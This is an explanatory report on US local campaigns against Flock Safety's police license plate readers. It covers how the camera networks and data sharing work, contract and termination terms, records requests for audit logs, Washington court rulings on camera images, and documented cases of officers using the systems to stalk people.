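# Local campaigns against police license plate readers in the United States: tactics, results and limits

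## How plate reader networks work and who decides to install them

Automated license plate readers (ALPRs), or plate readers for short, are cameras with software that records the plates of passing vehicles, along with the time and place. Police in the United States use them to look for stolen cars and missing people, and to find out which vehicles were near a crime. The largest American vendor is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017. It rents cameras to police departments, homeowners' associations and businesses, and runs the database that holds their records. Since mid-2025 residents in many parts of the country have campaigned against the cameras, and a growing number of local governments have ended their contracts, switched the cameras off or limited their use.

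Much of the argument concerns what happens after the camera has taken its picture, so it helps to follow one picture through the system.

### One car, one camera

Bellevue, Kentucky, a small city across the Ohio River from Cincinnati, signed a contract for eight Flock cameras in December 2025.

Flock Safety (2025) describes its standard camera, the Falcon, as solar-powered and motion-activated, with the same kind of cellular connection as a phone. The camera sits on a pole with a solar panel and needs no power line or cable, so a crew can put one up on almost any roadside. When a car passes, the camera photographs it and sends the image to Flock's servers, where software reads the plate number and issuing state and classifies the vehicle by make, body type and color. In a quote for one customer, Flock Safety also offers searches by decals, bumper stickers, roof racks and missing or temporary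 plates. An officer can therefore search even when a witness remembers only a dark SUV with a roof rack.

*How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026), a company explainer, gives plate readers an accuracy of over 96% for the characters and over 97% for the state. If the first figure counts whole plates, up to four readings in a hundred could contain a mistake.

Each record holds an image of the plate and one of the vehicle, the plate number and state, the vehicle's characteristics, the date, the time and the camera's location, according to Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025). It contains no name or address, as the company often points out, but police can still look up a plate's registered owner in state motor vehicle files.

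Next the system compares the plate with hot lists of wanted plates and sends an alert if it finds a match. The main list comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and states supply their own. Flock Safety refreshes these lists at least every 24 hours, so a stolen car recovered in the morning could still trigger an alert that afternoon. Customers can also add their own lists. A Flock brochure illustrates the feature with an Amber Alert, a stolen car and a suspended student entering a campus.

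When a plate matches, officers get a notification with the location. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the software must match the issuing state as well as the number, that it drops low-confidence readings, and that an officer is supposed to compare the plate by eye before stopping anyone. Langley gives a rate of fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but that figure includes only reported errors.

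The car in Bellevue is not on any list, but Flock still stores its record in Amazon's cloud service for government customers. A system used only to catch wanted cars could delete the record after finding no match. New Hampshire, where police must delete records unconnected to a crime within three minutes, comes close to requiring that, according to *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026), a guide for campaigners from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization.

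The retention period is how long an agency keeps records of vehicles that matched no hot list. Bellevue's contract sets it at 30 days, which was Flock's default for nine years. On August 13, 2026, Langley cut the default to seven days, arguing that police run over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week. Detectives can still preserve particular records for an open case. The change is smaller than it sounds because existing customers keep their current period unless they ask for a new one. Raleigh, North Carolina, was still keeping records for 30 days in September, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* More than a dozen states have some kind of plate reader law, Watford reported for the news service Stateline in August, but there is no consistent national framework.

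### A search from another state

Two weeks later, a detective in Georgia types in the plate number. The Bellevue police control the sharing setting that determines whether their record comes up. They can keep their records to themselves, share them with chosen agencies one by one, or join a statewide or national pool. In its agreement with the town of Lysander, New York, Flock Safety (2025) offers a lookup across every camera in the state whose owner has opted in, and a similar nationwide lookup. The detective's search is a network search, meaning that one agency searches records collected by other agencies' cameras, and nobody in Bellevue has to approve it.

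The Georgia detective has a good chance of success. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75% of its police customers had enrolled in the national lookup, the ACLU analyst Stanley (2025) reports in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out*. Stanley's colleagues sent records requests to more than 80 Massachusetts police departments and learned that about 7,000 agencies and organizations across the country could search data on the state's drivers. Massachusetts law bars its police from helping out-of-state police in matters of abortion or gender-affirming care.

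Officials have not always known their own sharing settings. In Mountain View, California, police discovered in early 2026 that a nationwide setting had given federal agencies, including the Air Force, access to the city's records. A statewide lookup had also been active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras since they were installed. More than 250 California agencies had used it for some 600,000 searches, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which blames Flock for enabling both settings without notice. In Syracuse, New York, police shared records nationally by mistake, which led to 4.4 million searches in one year, according to the ACLU's guide. A nationwide search runs through every camera in the pool, so the figure shows how many people could have looked at Syracuse's records, though most of the officers searching may have had no interest in the city.

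Flock has since added controls. In August 2025 it began to label federal agencies as a separate kind of user and stopped adding them to the statewide and nationwide pools, as Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) explains. Federal agencies can no longer search those pools directly, but a local officer can still run a search on a federal agent's behalf. The sheriff's office in Warren County, Virginia, confirmed to reporters that it had done so for immigration agents. Flock also lets agencies block searches that contain certain keywords, and since December 2025 every search has required an offense type from a menu, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. Under Langley's August 2026 changes, one city can also allow another's searches for stolen cars and missing people while blocking those for immigration enforcement. All of these filters rely on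 what the searching officer enters, so an officer can get around them by entering something false.

Flock keeps an audit log of every search, showing who searched, when, for what plate and with what stated reason. For years each agency could decide how closely to read the log, and when Langley wrote in August 2026, little more than a third of customers had adopted the company's tool for spotting abnormal searches. Fortune (2026) reported that the tool will become compulsory for police customers by January 1, 2027, with an automatic lockout for suspicious users. Police will also have to enter a case code for each search except in emergencies, when an administrator must review the exception afterwards.

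### What the city rents

A Flock contract usually consists of an order form, a master services agreement, a plan of camera locations and a schedule of fees for moving or replacing cameras, as the Flock critic van Pelt explains in *Flock is altering the deal. Pray it does not alter it further*. The order form resembles an ordinary purchase order and often appears in council minutes. The terms for ending the contract are in the master services agreement, which is longer.

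Bellevue's contract with Flock Safety (2026), which both sides signed on December 18, 2025, is a typical example. The city pays $21,600 a year for 24 months, or $2,700 per camera per year. Flock discounted installation by $6,800. The local news site LINK nky (2025) reported a total of about $24,000 when the council approved the deal a week before the signing, but the order form totals $43,200.

For this money the city gets a service, while Flock owns the cameras and poles, which the city may not remove, move or adjust. When the contract ends, Flock takes them down within what the agreement calls a "commercially reasonable" period. The city owns the images and data but licenses them to Flock to run the service. Flock also has a perpetual right to use anonymized data, including to train its software. It may disclose images to police, other officials or third parties if the law requires it,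 or if the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary for a legal process, an emergency or certain other purposes.

These clauses vary by customer, so a campaigner in one town cannot rely on another town's contract. Stanley found that the company's default agreement let Flock disclose data "for investigative purposes" even where a department had restricted access to its own officers. Boston's police had negotiated that language out. In February 2026 Flock rewrote its standard terms to include a perpetual right to use customer data to support and improve its services. Stanley objected that the company could keep using a town's data after the town had left. Flock replied that the provision is standard in the software industry and does not permit the sale of data.

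The Bellevue contract makes early termination hard because it gives the city no general right to leave. The city can terminate if Flock commits a material breach and fails to cure it within 30 days, in which case Flock refunds the unused part of the fee. The city can also leave without penalty, on 30 days' written notice, if no public money is available for the contract. This makes defunding (removing the money for a contract from the budget) a practical tool. Flock's online standard terms used to prevent customers from terminating this way because of discretionary budget decisions. In *Building on Trust*, Haley (2026), the company's chief legal officer, announced the removal of that restriction in August 2026, but the new terms do not apply to customers who signed a standalone agreement. When Troy, Michigan, bought cameras through a reseller, Insight's *Quotation* (2023) included a note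 that Flock charges a fee for early termination.

Nonrenewal, or letting the contract expire, is simpler as long as someone tracks the deadline. Bellevue's contract lapses unless the city gives notice to renew. But the order form that Flock Safety wrote for Monroe, Washington, renews automatically unless the city objects 30 days before the end. New Bedford, Massachusetts, gave written notice on October 8, 2026, that it would not renew a contract that expired on November 12 (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*).

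Bellevue settled on a pause, which turns the cameras off but leaves the contract in force. In September 2026 its council voted unanimously to disable them for the rest of the contract term, which had more than a year left, LINK nky reported. One council member warned that taking them down could be costly.

### The size of the network

Flock had more than 119,000 cameras in mid-August 2026, according to WHMI's *Flock Safety Instituting New Privacy Measures in Response to Backlash* (2026). The Next Web's *Florida and Texas both moved against Flock cameras in a single week* puts the number at about 120,000 across 49 states. The ACLU estimates fewer, 80,000 to 100,000, in a figure Common Dreams carried in July. Flock says its network produces more than 20 billion plate scans a month in over 5,000 communities, which is roughly 5,500 scans per camera per day if there are 120,000 cameras. The number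 of police agencies with access is less certain. The ACLU's national figure is "more than 5,000," while the Massachusetts records show 7,000 agencies and organizations, which may include customers that are not police.

In local debates, Flock's most important competitors are Motorola Solutions, which sells plate readers through its subsidiary Vigilant Solutions, and Axon. The ACLU considers their business model much the same as Flock's and opposes all three companies. Switching vendors may therefore change very little. In early December 2026, Flock announced that it would cut 28% of its workforce, nearly 400 jobs, after growing more slowly than expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

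### Who can say yes

Who decides on plate readers varies across American local governments. In a city, it is usually the elected council, which approves large contracts and the budget. Bellevue's council debated Flock on and off from April 2025 before a tied vote, which Mayor Charlie Cleves broke in favor of the cameras. It was the council's first tie in at least seven years, according to LINK nky's *Bellevue agrees to two-year contract for Flock security cameras*. In many cities, the mayor or an appointed city manager can also sign smaller purchases without council approval.

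The police chief runs the system from day to day and can usually switch it off. Mountain View's chief shut down all 30 of the city's cameras on February 2, 2026, three weeks before the council voted to end the contract.

In counties, voters elect the sheriff, who does not take orders on policing from the county board, but the board controls the budget. Riverside County's *Submittal to the Board of Supervisors* (2023) shows that the California county's sheriff needed the supervisors' approval in October 2023 for 538 cameras, at a cost of up to $6.9 million through mid-2028, and asked them to waive competitive bidding. In April 2026, the board in Dane County, Wisconsin, voted to stop funding two dozen cameras. A sheriff can also choose to stop using cameras, as the sheriff in Jacksonville, Florida, did across Duval County in August 2026, after the state had revoked permits for cameras along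 its highways.

Installing a camera on the right-of-way, the publicly owned land along a road, requires permission from whoever owns the road. On a state highway, that is the state transportation department, regardless of the city council's position.

Private owners can put cameras on their own land without a public body's approval. Homeowners' associations are a large part of this market. Flock Safety's *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet* describes a "Safe List" on which residents register their plates, so that after a crime the association can quickly separate neighbors from outsiders. Police can also gain access to private cameras' records. Lysander's agreement allows requests for direct access to private cameras in neighborhoods, schools and businesses, and the Tulsa Police Department has a standard agreement that camera owners can use to share data with police agencies that use Flock. Through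 such arrangements, officers can search cameras at the entrance to a subdivision even if the local council has rejected all public cameras.

### How cameras arrive without a vote

Plate readers are cheap enough that most people don't notice when one is bought, and a purchase that small rarely needs a public hearing. Across several contracts, a camera costs between $2,500 and $3,000 a year. Flock Safety sent Ashland City, Tennessee, an order form for a single camera at $2,850 for the first year, including installation.

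Larger orders can also avoid some of the scrutiny. In December 2023, Bloomington, Indiana, bought a two-year, $66,500 contract through a sole-source request, which skips competitive bidding on the grounds that only one company can supply the product. The city later published the paperwork. Troy used a cooperative purchasing contract, which lets a city buy on terms another body has already negotiated. Both methods are lawful and routine, but they remove a stage at which someone outside the police department might have asked what the cameras were for.

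Police sometimes get the cameras for free. In Newport, Kentucky, next door to Bellevue, police put up Flock cameras on a free trial in 2026 without bringing a contract to the city commissioners. WVXU (2026), a Cincinnati radio station, reported in early July that the department had no plans to present one and had not said when the trial would end. Within a week, the department had decided against a permanent contract. If it had sought one, the commissioners would have been voting on cameras that police were already using.

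Grants have a similar effect, because the local body doesn't have to pay for the cameras itself. In Texas, a state agency's grants ranged from $7,000 for two cameras in Bellmead to about $1.7 million for 201 in Dallas. A neighboring public body that few voters follow can also pay. Under Flock Safety's *Government Agency Agreement* (2024), a utility district in Fort Bend County, Texas, pays $30,000 a year for ten cameras that a constable's office uses.

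Even basic facts about plate reader contracts can be hard to find. When LINK nky (2026) asked the sheriff's office in Kenton County, Kentucky, what its plate readers cost, the office could not locate the pricing information for its contract.

### From mid-2025 to December 2026

Local governments began ending contracts more often in the second half of 2025, after the news site 404 Media reported in May that Texas police had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. In January 2026 Santa Cruz became the first California city to vote to terminate its Flock contract, and Mountain View followed in February. In July Cleveland's council instead voted 9 to 6 to extend its contract for six months with added privacy protections, according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026). The turning point came in August, when 93 cities and counties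 dropped Flock by one advocacy group's count, and in September Albany, California, also rejected a smaller replacement system from Motorola, Aleksey (2026) reported in *Flock is out*. On November 3 voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras by 25,436 to 21,673 in an advisory vote that the council had promised to honor, according to Percival's *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (2026). San Diego's council voted unanimously on November 16 to terminate its contract, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). On December 2 the council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its contract expire on Christmas Day, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

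## Finding out who searches the data: records requests, audit logs and camera maps

A police department that rents Flock cameras can download a list of searches by outside agencies that included its cameras. In many states, a resident can get the same list through a public records request under the state's open records law. Several of the 2026 cancellations began with such a request.

### What to ask for

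Flock's software produces two main audit logs. The organization audit lists searches by the department's own officers, and the network audit lists searches by other agencies that included the department's cameras. Two guides, Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* and Santa Cruz Local's *A guide for California reporters and researchers*, advise people to request both by name. Police sometimes reply that they don't know where their logs are, and the exact names help them find the logs in the "Insights" tab and download them as spreadsheets. Some departments also post a search log, without officers' names, on a "transparency portal" that Flock runs.

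The logs do not show how the department set the system up, so Have I Been Flocked? suggests also requesting the sharing file, which lists who shares with whom on the day someone exports it, and the event log, which records changes to the settings and who made them. Some settings appear only on pages in the software, so a requester has to ask for screenshots. The contract is also worth requesting because it gives the expiry date and the terms for ending it.

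California agencies have 10 days to say whether they hold the records and when they will release them, and can take another 14 in some cases. Some charge a fee, which journalists and people acting in the public interest can ask them to waive.

### Reading a log

Each line of a network audit records one search. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (Van Pelt, 2025) reproduces a line from November 17, 2025, when the US Postal Inspection Service searched a week of records from 54,164 cameras in 3,241 networks. The reason given is a seven-digit number, so a reader can't tell whom the inspectors were looking for or why.

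Anyone with a spreadsheet program can total the searches by agency and filter the reasons for words such as "immigration." The totals are easy to misread, though, because a log does not show whether a search found anything, and most searches cover thousands of networks at once. Fewer than 500 of the 4.4 million searches that included Syracuse's cameras were of Syracuse alone, according to Central Current's *Syracuse police exposed driver data to thousands of cops around the country*. Outside agencies searched the five cameras in Bridgewater, Virginia, 6.9 million times in a year. Those cameras record some 60,000 vehicles a month, so there were roughly ten searches for every vehicle counted over the year. In both places, the total is a better measure of how exposed the records were than of how often anyone looked at them.

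Because a national search is recorded in thousands of logs, one department's records can show what another has redacted. Police in Capitola, California, redacted the reasons for outside searches. Santa Cruz Local matched their log by agency and time with one from Mukilteo, Washington, where police had left the reasons visible. The reason for a Dallas police search at 2:41 a.m. on January 1, redacted in Capitola's log, appeared in Mukilteo's as "ICE+ERO," probably the Enforcement and Removal Operations branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

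### Pflugerville: one request, one month

Pflugerville, a city of about 68,000 near Austin, Texas, had used Flock cameras since 2020. Its contract ended on July 31, 2026, but the cameras kept running while the city negotiated a two-year extension with new privacy terms. Sam Aly, a resident, filed a request under the Texas Public Information Act, according to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026).

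In the six months the records covered, 459 outside organizations ran nearly 1.6 million searches that included Pflugerville's cameras, FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas* reported. The city's own police ran 5,078, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*, so outsiders searched more than 300 times as often.

The names of the organizations that searched the data were more damaging than the total number of searches. Flock's public page for the city listed 78 organizations with access, all in Texas, and the city said it had authorized 83. So at least 376 of the 459 organizations that searched the data had no permission, and some of those were in other states. The 1.6 million searches include those by authorized agencies, so the number of unauthorized searches is lower, but it isn't known. Out-of-state police made at least 865 of the searches.

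Council member Jonathan Coffman phoned the city manager and posted that, according to staff, they had correctly configured the system to block statewide and national sharing. "It happened anyway," he wrote. A city spokesperson later said Flock had told police about a bug that let Pflugerville's records appear in national searches. Flock's monthly dashboard reports had shown only searches by the city's police and approved agencies. An officer could have read those reports every month and missed the problem, which is a strong argument for getting the raw log.

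The city manager, James Hartshorn, had staff cover the lenses and shut the system down before the council met. More than 150 people wrote to urge an end to the contract, and on August 25 the council voted unanimously to end it. The police chief, Willie Richards, called plate readers a valuable tool, but even he had lost confidence in the vendor. The timing helped because the old contract was already over, so the council only had to turn down the new one.

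Mayor Doug Weiss left open the possibility of using another vendor with better safeguards. *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026) reports that in October the council adopted a policy that tightens oversight of surveillance tools, artificial intelligence and data sharing. The city had said earlier the policy would require council approval for high-risk systems such as plate readers.

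### How the findings reached other councils

Mountain View's police department regularly audited its own officers' searches but had paid little attention to searches by outsiders. A local newspaper's records request in July 2025 helped prompt a deeper review, and police then found the open sharing settings described earlier. "Why wasn't it caught sooner? I couldn't tell you," the police chief, Mike Canfield, told the paper, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

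Reporters also checked the agencies that did have permission. One was the El Cajon Police Department, which had run about 7,000 searches in a year. California's attorney general was suing the department for allegedly sharing plate data out of state. Mountain View ended El Cajon's access after the newspaper asked about it. The story appeared on January 30, 2026, and Canfield switched the cameras off three days later. Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026) reported that Canfield then advised the council to terminate the contract. The council agreed unanimously on February 24. City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026) credits the discovery to an audit that the police initiated and does not mention the newspaper.

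Conor Healy of IPVM, a firm that researches the security industry, found Syracuse police in another department's log, listed among the agencies searching its cameras, according to Central Current's *Syracuse police have been searching a license plate reader database*. Experts told the news site that Syracuse could do this only if it had opened its own records in return. Central Current's *A simple step by Syracuse police exposed drivers' data* explains how the department had done so. Deputy Chief Richard Shoff told a council committee that other departments had sent messages offering access to their data, and that accepting an offer automatically opted Syracuse in to sharing its own.

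The Syracuse mayor's expert group had approved the readers on the condition that outside police submit a written request for each search. It had also told the police department to publish regular audits, but the department had published none. Officers had labeled 2,097 of the 4.4 million searches as immigration-related, about one in 2,100. The police ended out-of-state access, but the program continued after the committee hearing. Syracuse has since chosen Axon for its next plate readers, and the police promise a transparency portal and quarterly audits, Central Current reported.

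In June 2025 the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism asked every Virginia police agency with Flock cameras for a year of audit logs. Only the town of Bridgewater and Mecklenburg County replied in full. WHRO's *One sleepy Virginia town. Nearly 7 million hits on its surveillance network* (2025) reports that more than 4,600 agencies, from every state, had searched the records of Bridgewater's 6,600 residents and anyone else who drove through. The reporters found no mention of the cameras in town meeting minutes or the monthly newsletter.

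By the time the story ran that September, a new state law had banned sharing data with federal and out-of-state police. But the findings prompted Anna Cubbage, a resident who had thought the devices were speed cameras, to start organizing a campaign. Manley (2026) reported in *Rockingham County installs Flock cameras as Harrisonburg, Elkton eliminate them* that a local group, Deflock the Valley, filed its own records requests and learned that police in the area had bought cameras directly from Flock without council votes.

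Volunteers knocked on doors and placed material in church newsletters, and on August 11, 2026, nearly 80 people came to a council meeting with Cubbage. The council postponed its decision. Later that month the town hired a new police chief, Steven Cason, who recommended taking the cameras down. On September 8 all seven council members voted to cancel, and officials covered the cameras with bags within hours. The resolution also rules out substantially the same system under another name, according to WVTF's *A small Virginia town de-Flocks* (2026).

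Pflugerville and Mountain View moved fastest, and in both places the log contradicted a specific assurance about who had access. The pattern does not hold everywhere. In Syracuse, police had broken a clear condition, but the program survived its hearing in mid-2025, before most of the cancellations elsewhere. In Cleveland, reporters analyzed nearly 8 million searches of the city's cameras, and the city was still considering extending its contract, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland may extend its Flock license plate reader contract*.

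### Where requests fail

Some agencies refuse records requests outright. Everett and Arlington, in Washington State, told a local newspaper that the network audits were not city records because nobody at the city had opened them. Five nearby cities released theirs. Under Everett and Arlington's reasoning, a department that never checks outside searches can keep them secret.

Two lawyers for Prosser, another Washington city, doubted a similar argument. "i think we're on thin ice," one wrote in an email quoted in van Pelt's *Flock vs. FOIA*. The other asked whether the city might prefer to turn the cameras off, and noted that a city that loses a records case must pay the requester's legal fees. Prosser turned its cameras off two months later.

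Since July 1, 2025, a Virginia law has shielded network audits from disclosure. Elsewhere, requests stall; when Central Current published its findings, Syracuse had not acknowledged a request the site filed on June 6, 2025. Johnston, Iowa's contract with Flock requires the city to notify the company of a request for information the contract treats as confidential and give it at least ten days to go to court. One Arizona agency printed its spreadsheets and scanned them back in, which made them much harder to analyze.

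A September 2025 Flock guide to records requests tells agencies to consider redacting plates, search reasons and case numbers, negotiating a shorter time frame, and charging an upfront fee. Have I Been Flocked? recommends that requesters respond by asking for the legal basis of every redaction and pointing to what the same agency has released before. In many states, requesters can also complain to a board or the attorney general's office, which is cheaper than a lawsuit.

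Redaction can leave a log with little useful information. Mountain View blacked out the whole "reason" column because it might contain personal details, so the public cannot tell what about 600,000 unauthorized searches were for. In December 2025, Flock removed officers' names, plates, vehicle descriptions and free-text reasons from network audits, citing officer safety and active investigations. The searching agency's own log still includes names and plates, but a city can no longer tell from the network audit that an officer elsewhere is looking up the same car every night.

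Even a complete log may not help much if officers type "inv" or "sus" as their reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that a word like "investigation" can mean almost anything and that an officer can reuse a real case number for an improper search. Bridgewater's log also grew by more than 130,000 searches a week, far more than a small-town department could check.

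The transparency portals are a poor substitute. Flock representatives told Bridgewater officials that they could "adjust or hide any specific sections within the portal," according to emails that Manley's radio station obtained. In a form email to police in California and Washington, Flock staff wrote that "there is nothing the public can gain from" the portal's search log.

### The camera map and the search database

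Many residents don't know that their town has plate readers, let alone where they are. DeFlock, a website created by the activist Will Freeman, maps them publicly using volunteers' sightings and open sources. Flock sent Freeman a cease-and-desist letter claiming that the name diluted its trademark. EFF replied on Freeman's behalf that trademark dilution law exempts noncommercial use and criticism of the trademark's owner, according to its *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety's Cease and Desist Demand* (2025), and the site kept its name.

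In February 2025 the map showed more than 16,000 cameras, over a third of them Flock's. By early 2026 it showed more than 72,000, according to a reader's comment on the Mountain View Voice story. The map probably still misses a large share, since that total includes other brands and privately owned cameras, and Flock alone had about 119,000 cameras by August. A road without a marker may be one that no volunteer has checked. The map also includes some cameras that a request to the police could miss, such as those at apartment complexes and home improvement stores in Mountain View.

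Have I Been Flocked, run by van Pelt, is a database of police searches compiled from published logs and logs obtained through records requests. People can enter a license plate to see whether police have looked it up, but not whether a camera has photographed the car. As TechSpot explains, an empty result doesn't prove that nobody searched for the plate, because the site has only some of the logs.

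404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* found that the site has data on more than 2.3 million plates and tens of millions of searches. Much of the detail became public because a handful of police departments mistakenly released logs without redacting the plates. Since a national search appears in many logs, one careless release exposed investigations by thousands of other departments. A drawback of this tactic is that suspects can learn that detectives are interested in them, and anyone can learn that police have searched for a neighbor's car.

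Flock's contractor Cyble complained to the site's web hosts, telling the German host Hetzner that the site endangered officers and infringed Flock's intellectual property, according to van Pelt in *Flock and Cyble Inc. Pile on the Allegations*. Van Pelt intended to keep the site online when 404 Media reported on the dispute. Flock also emailed its police customers to warn them about the rise in records requests and suggested they consider temporarily switching from nationwide to statewide sharing, van Pelt reports in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. At least one department removed all out-of-state access after a review. That was a gain for the network's opponents, although Flock's email also promised new redaction tools.

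### When the pictures are public records

In Washington State the dispute was over the images themselves. In April 2025 Jose Rodriguez, an Oregon resident, asked the city of Stanwood for everything its Flock cameras had recorded between 5 and 6 p.m. on March 30. Rodriguez then asked Sedro-Woolley for footage from a half-hour window. In July the two cities asked the Skagit County Superior Court to rule that they could refuse the requests.

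The cities argued that an image becomes a public record only when an officer retrieves it, and that running a new search for a requester would mean creating a record. They also claimed an exemption for certain police intelligence. Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski rejected both arguments on November 6, 2025. She ruled that the images were public records because the cities paid for them and used them for police work. The exemption did not apply because it covers intelligence compiled for a specific case, and the cameras photographed all passing cars. Neidzwski saw "serious privacy implications" but held that they were not decisive, according to The Daily Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* (2025). The ruling did not address audit logs.

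Stanwood had switched its cameras off in May to wait for the outcome. Mountlake Terrace had approved a $54,000 contract in June by 5 votes to 2 but held off installing any cameras. On December 4 its council voted unanimously to cancel, citing public records concerns and division in the community. The city still owed $27,000 for the first year, according to The Daily Herald's *Mountlake Terrace cancels Flock Safety contract* (2025). Public records were only part of the reason cities canceled or paused their cameras. Reports that federal agencies had searched local cameras also came out that fall, and Lynnwood paused its cameras three days before the ruling. Redmond, which had also switched its cameras off, canceled its contract in July 2026, and Flock had removed all 24 cameras by November, according to *City of Redmond removes all Flock cameras* (Wixey, 2026).

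Everett fought its own case against Rodriguez and lost on February 24, 2026. The city's attorney, Ramsey Ramerman, warned that a stalker could use a records request to work out a victim's daily routine. Judge Joseph Wilson asked whether the city should be allowed to invade everybody's privacy while nobody else had access to the footage, according to The Daily Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026). The next day, Mayor Cassie Franklin paused the city's 68 cameras because the ruling might force the city to give "millions of images to anyone who asks," according to The Daily Herald's *Everett temporarily pauses Flock camera network* (2026).

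The privacy objection to releasing plate records is serious. Spokane County Sheriff Nowels told InvestigateWest that a violent man who knows what car his former partner drives could request every sighting of it from the past month (*Washington scrambles to regulate license plate cameras that could aid stalkers*). But storing the records also creates a risk, because an officer with a login could misuse them. The ACLU of Georgia recommends exempting plate numbers and vehicle images from open records laws while keeping audit logs public. That would protect drivers and still let residents check on the police.

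Washington's governor signed a law on March 31 exempting the footage from new records requests. Everett turned its cameras back on a week later, after a six-week pause, and in June approved a $25,000 settlement with Rodriguez, according to The Daily Herald's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026). Sedro-Woolley and Stanwood still had to hand over the images because a Skagit judge held that the new law did not cancel requests already filed, according to Cascadia Daily News' *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*.

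## The evidence officials weighed: misuse, errors and crimes solved

By the fall of 2026, a council member deciding on plate readers could find long lists of officers who had misused them and equally long lists of crimes that police said they had solved using the readers. The two are hard to compare because the evidence of misuse is mostly individual cases with dates and search counts, while the evidence of benefit is mostly company totals and police chiefs' testimony.

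### Officers who searched for people they knew

In August 2026 the Washington Post counted at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages of court documents and internal police reports and interviewed seven alleged victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the investigation, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. In other cases, the authorities did not say who the targets were. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system, and the rest involved competing products.

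One case shows how hard it is for a victim to discover this kind of tracking. The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. By her account, she asked a mechanic three times to check her car for trackers. The chief eventually texted her that he had used Flock and promised not to look again. Months later, she learned the actual number of searches from the website Have I Been Flocked. A judge denied her a restraining order because she could not prove that the stalking was continuing. State agents arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died in April 2026, before a trial.

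The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm in Virginia that is suing two cities over their cameras, keeps a longer list. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) had 279 entries by October, up from "more than 100" in an earlier copy. Besides stalking, it covers wrongful stops, forbidden data sharing and cameras whose owners officials could not identify. Many entries concern a single officer, so five firings in Albany, Georgia, make five entries. Many are still allegations, and a few are minor, such as one about a deputy in Tift County, Georgia, who ran searches on himself. The institute was the first to compile some of the Post's cases, so adding the two counts would count some officers twice.

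The case the Texas governor's office cited came from Lufkin, an East Texas city of about 34,000. The police department began an audit after hearing of possible problems with its Flock system, and the chief asked the Texas Rangers to investigate. On August 24, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts of misusing official information. The officer allegedly tracked 11 people for more than a year, according to Jalopnik's *Police Officer Racks Up 100 Felony Counts Allegedly Using Flock Cameras*. The institute reports more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

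The Next Web, citing the Houston news site Chron, gives a much larger figure of 45,318 searches in the officer's history on Have I Been Flocked, "over about 210 days, roughly 74 a day." Those numbers are inconsistent, since 45,318 searches over 210 days would be about 216 a day, and at 74 a day they would take about 612 days, or 20 months. The longer period fits better with the allegation of more than a year of tracking, but that does not show which number is wrong. Have I Been Flocked describes its data as incomplete, and the total presumably includes ordinary police work. The officer's 3,470 searches for one plate, each with "investigation" given as the reason, are a better measure of the alleged misuse.

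### How much misuse goes unnoticed

Flock told the Post that officers who misuse the system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Forty-six known cases would be about one user in 3,000. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, called the number "infinitesimally small." He also credited Flock with exposing officers who would otherwise have escaped punishment. This claim has some merit, because an officer who follows a former partner by car leaves no audit log.

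But the ratio means little unless departments catch most of the misuse, and the cases suggest they don't. In Greenfield, Indiana, a sheriff's deputy faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 searches of a wife, an ex-girlfriend and others. An officer in Shively, Kentucky, searched 2,048 times between January and May 2026 for two vehicles registered to the mother of the officer's child, according to KQ2. The mother already had an order of protection, according to the institute's entry. Supervisors who read their department's log even occasionally should have noticed this many searches.

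People outside the department often noticed the misuse first. In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly tracked a romantic partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months. The case came to light only when the victims looked up their own plates online, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. In about ten of the database's entries, a reporter asked about the misuse or discovered it before the department acted.

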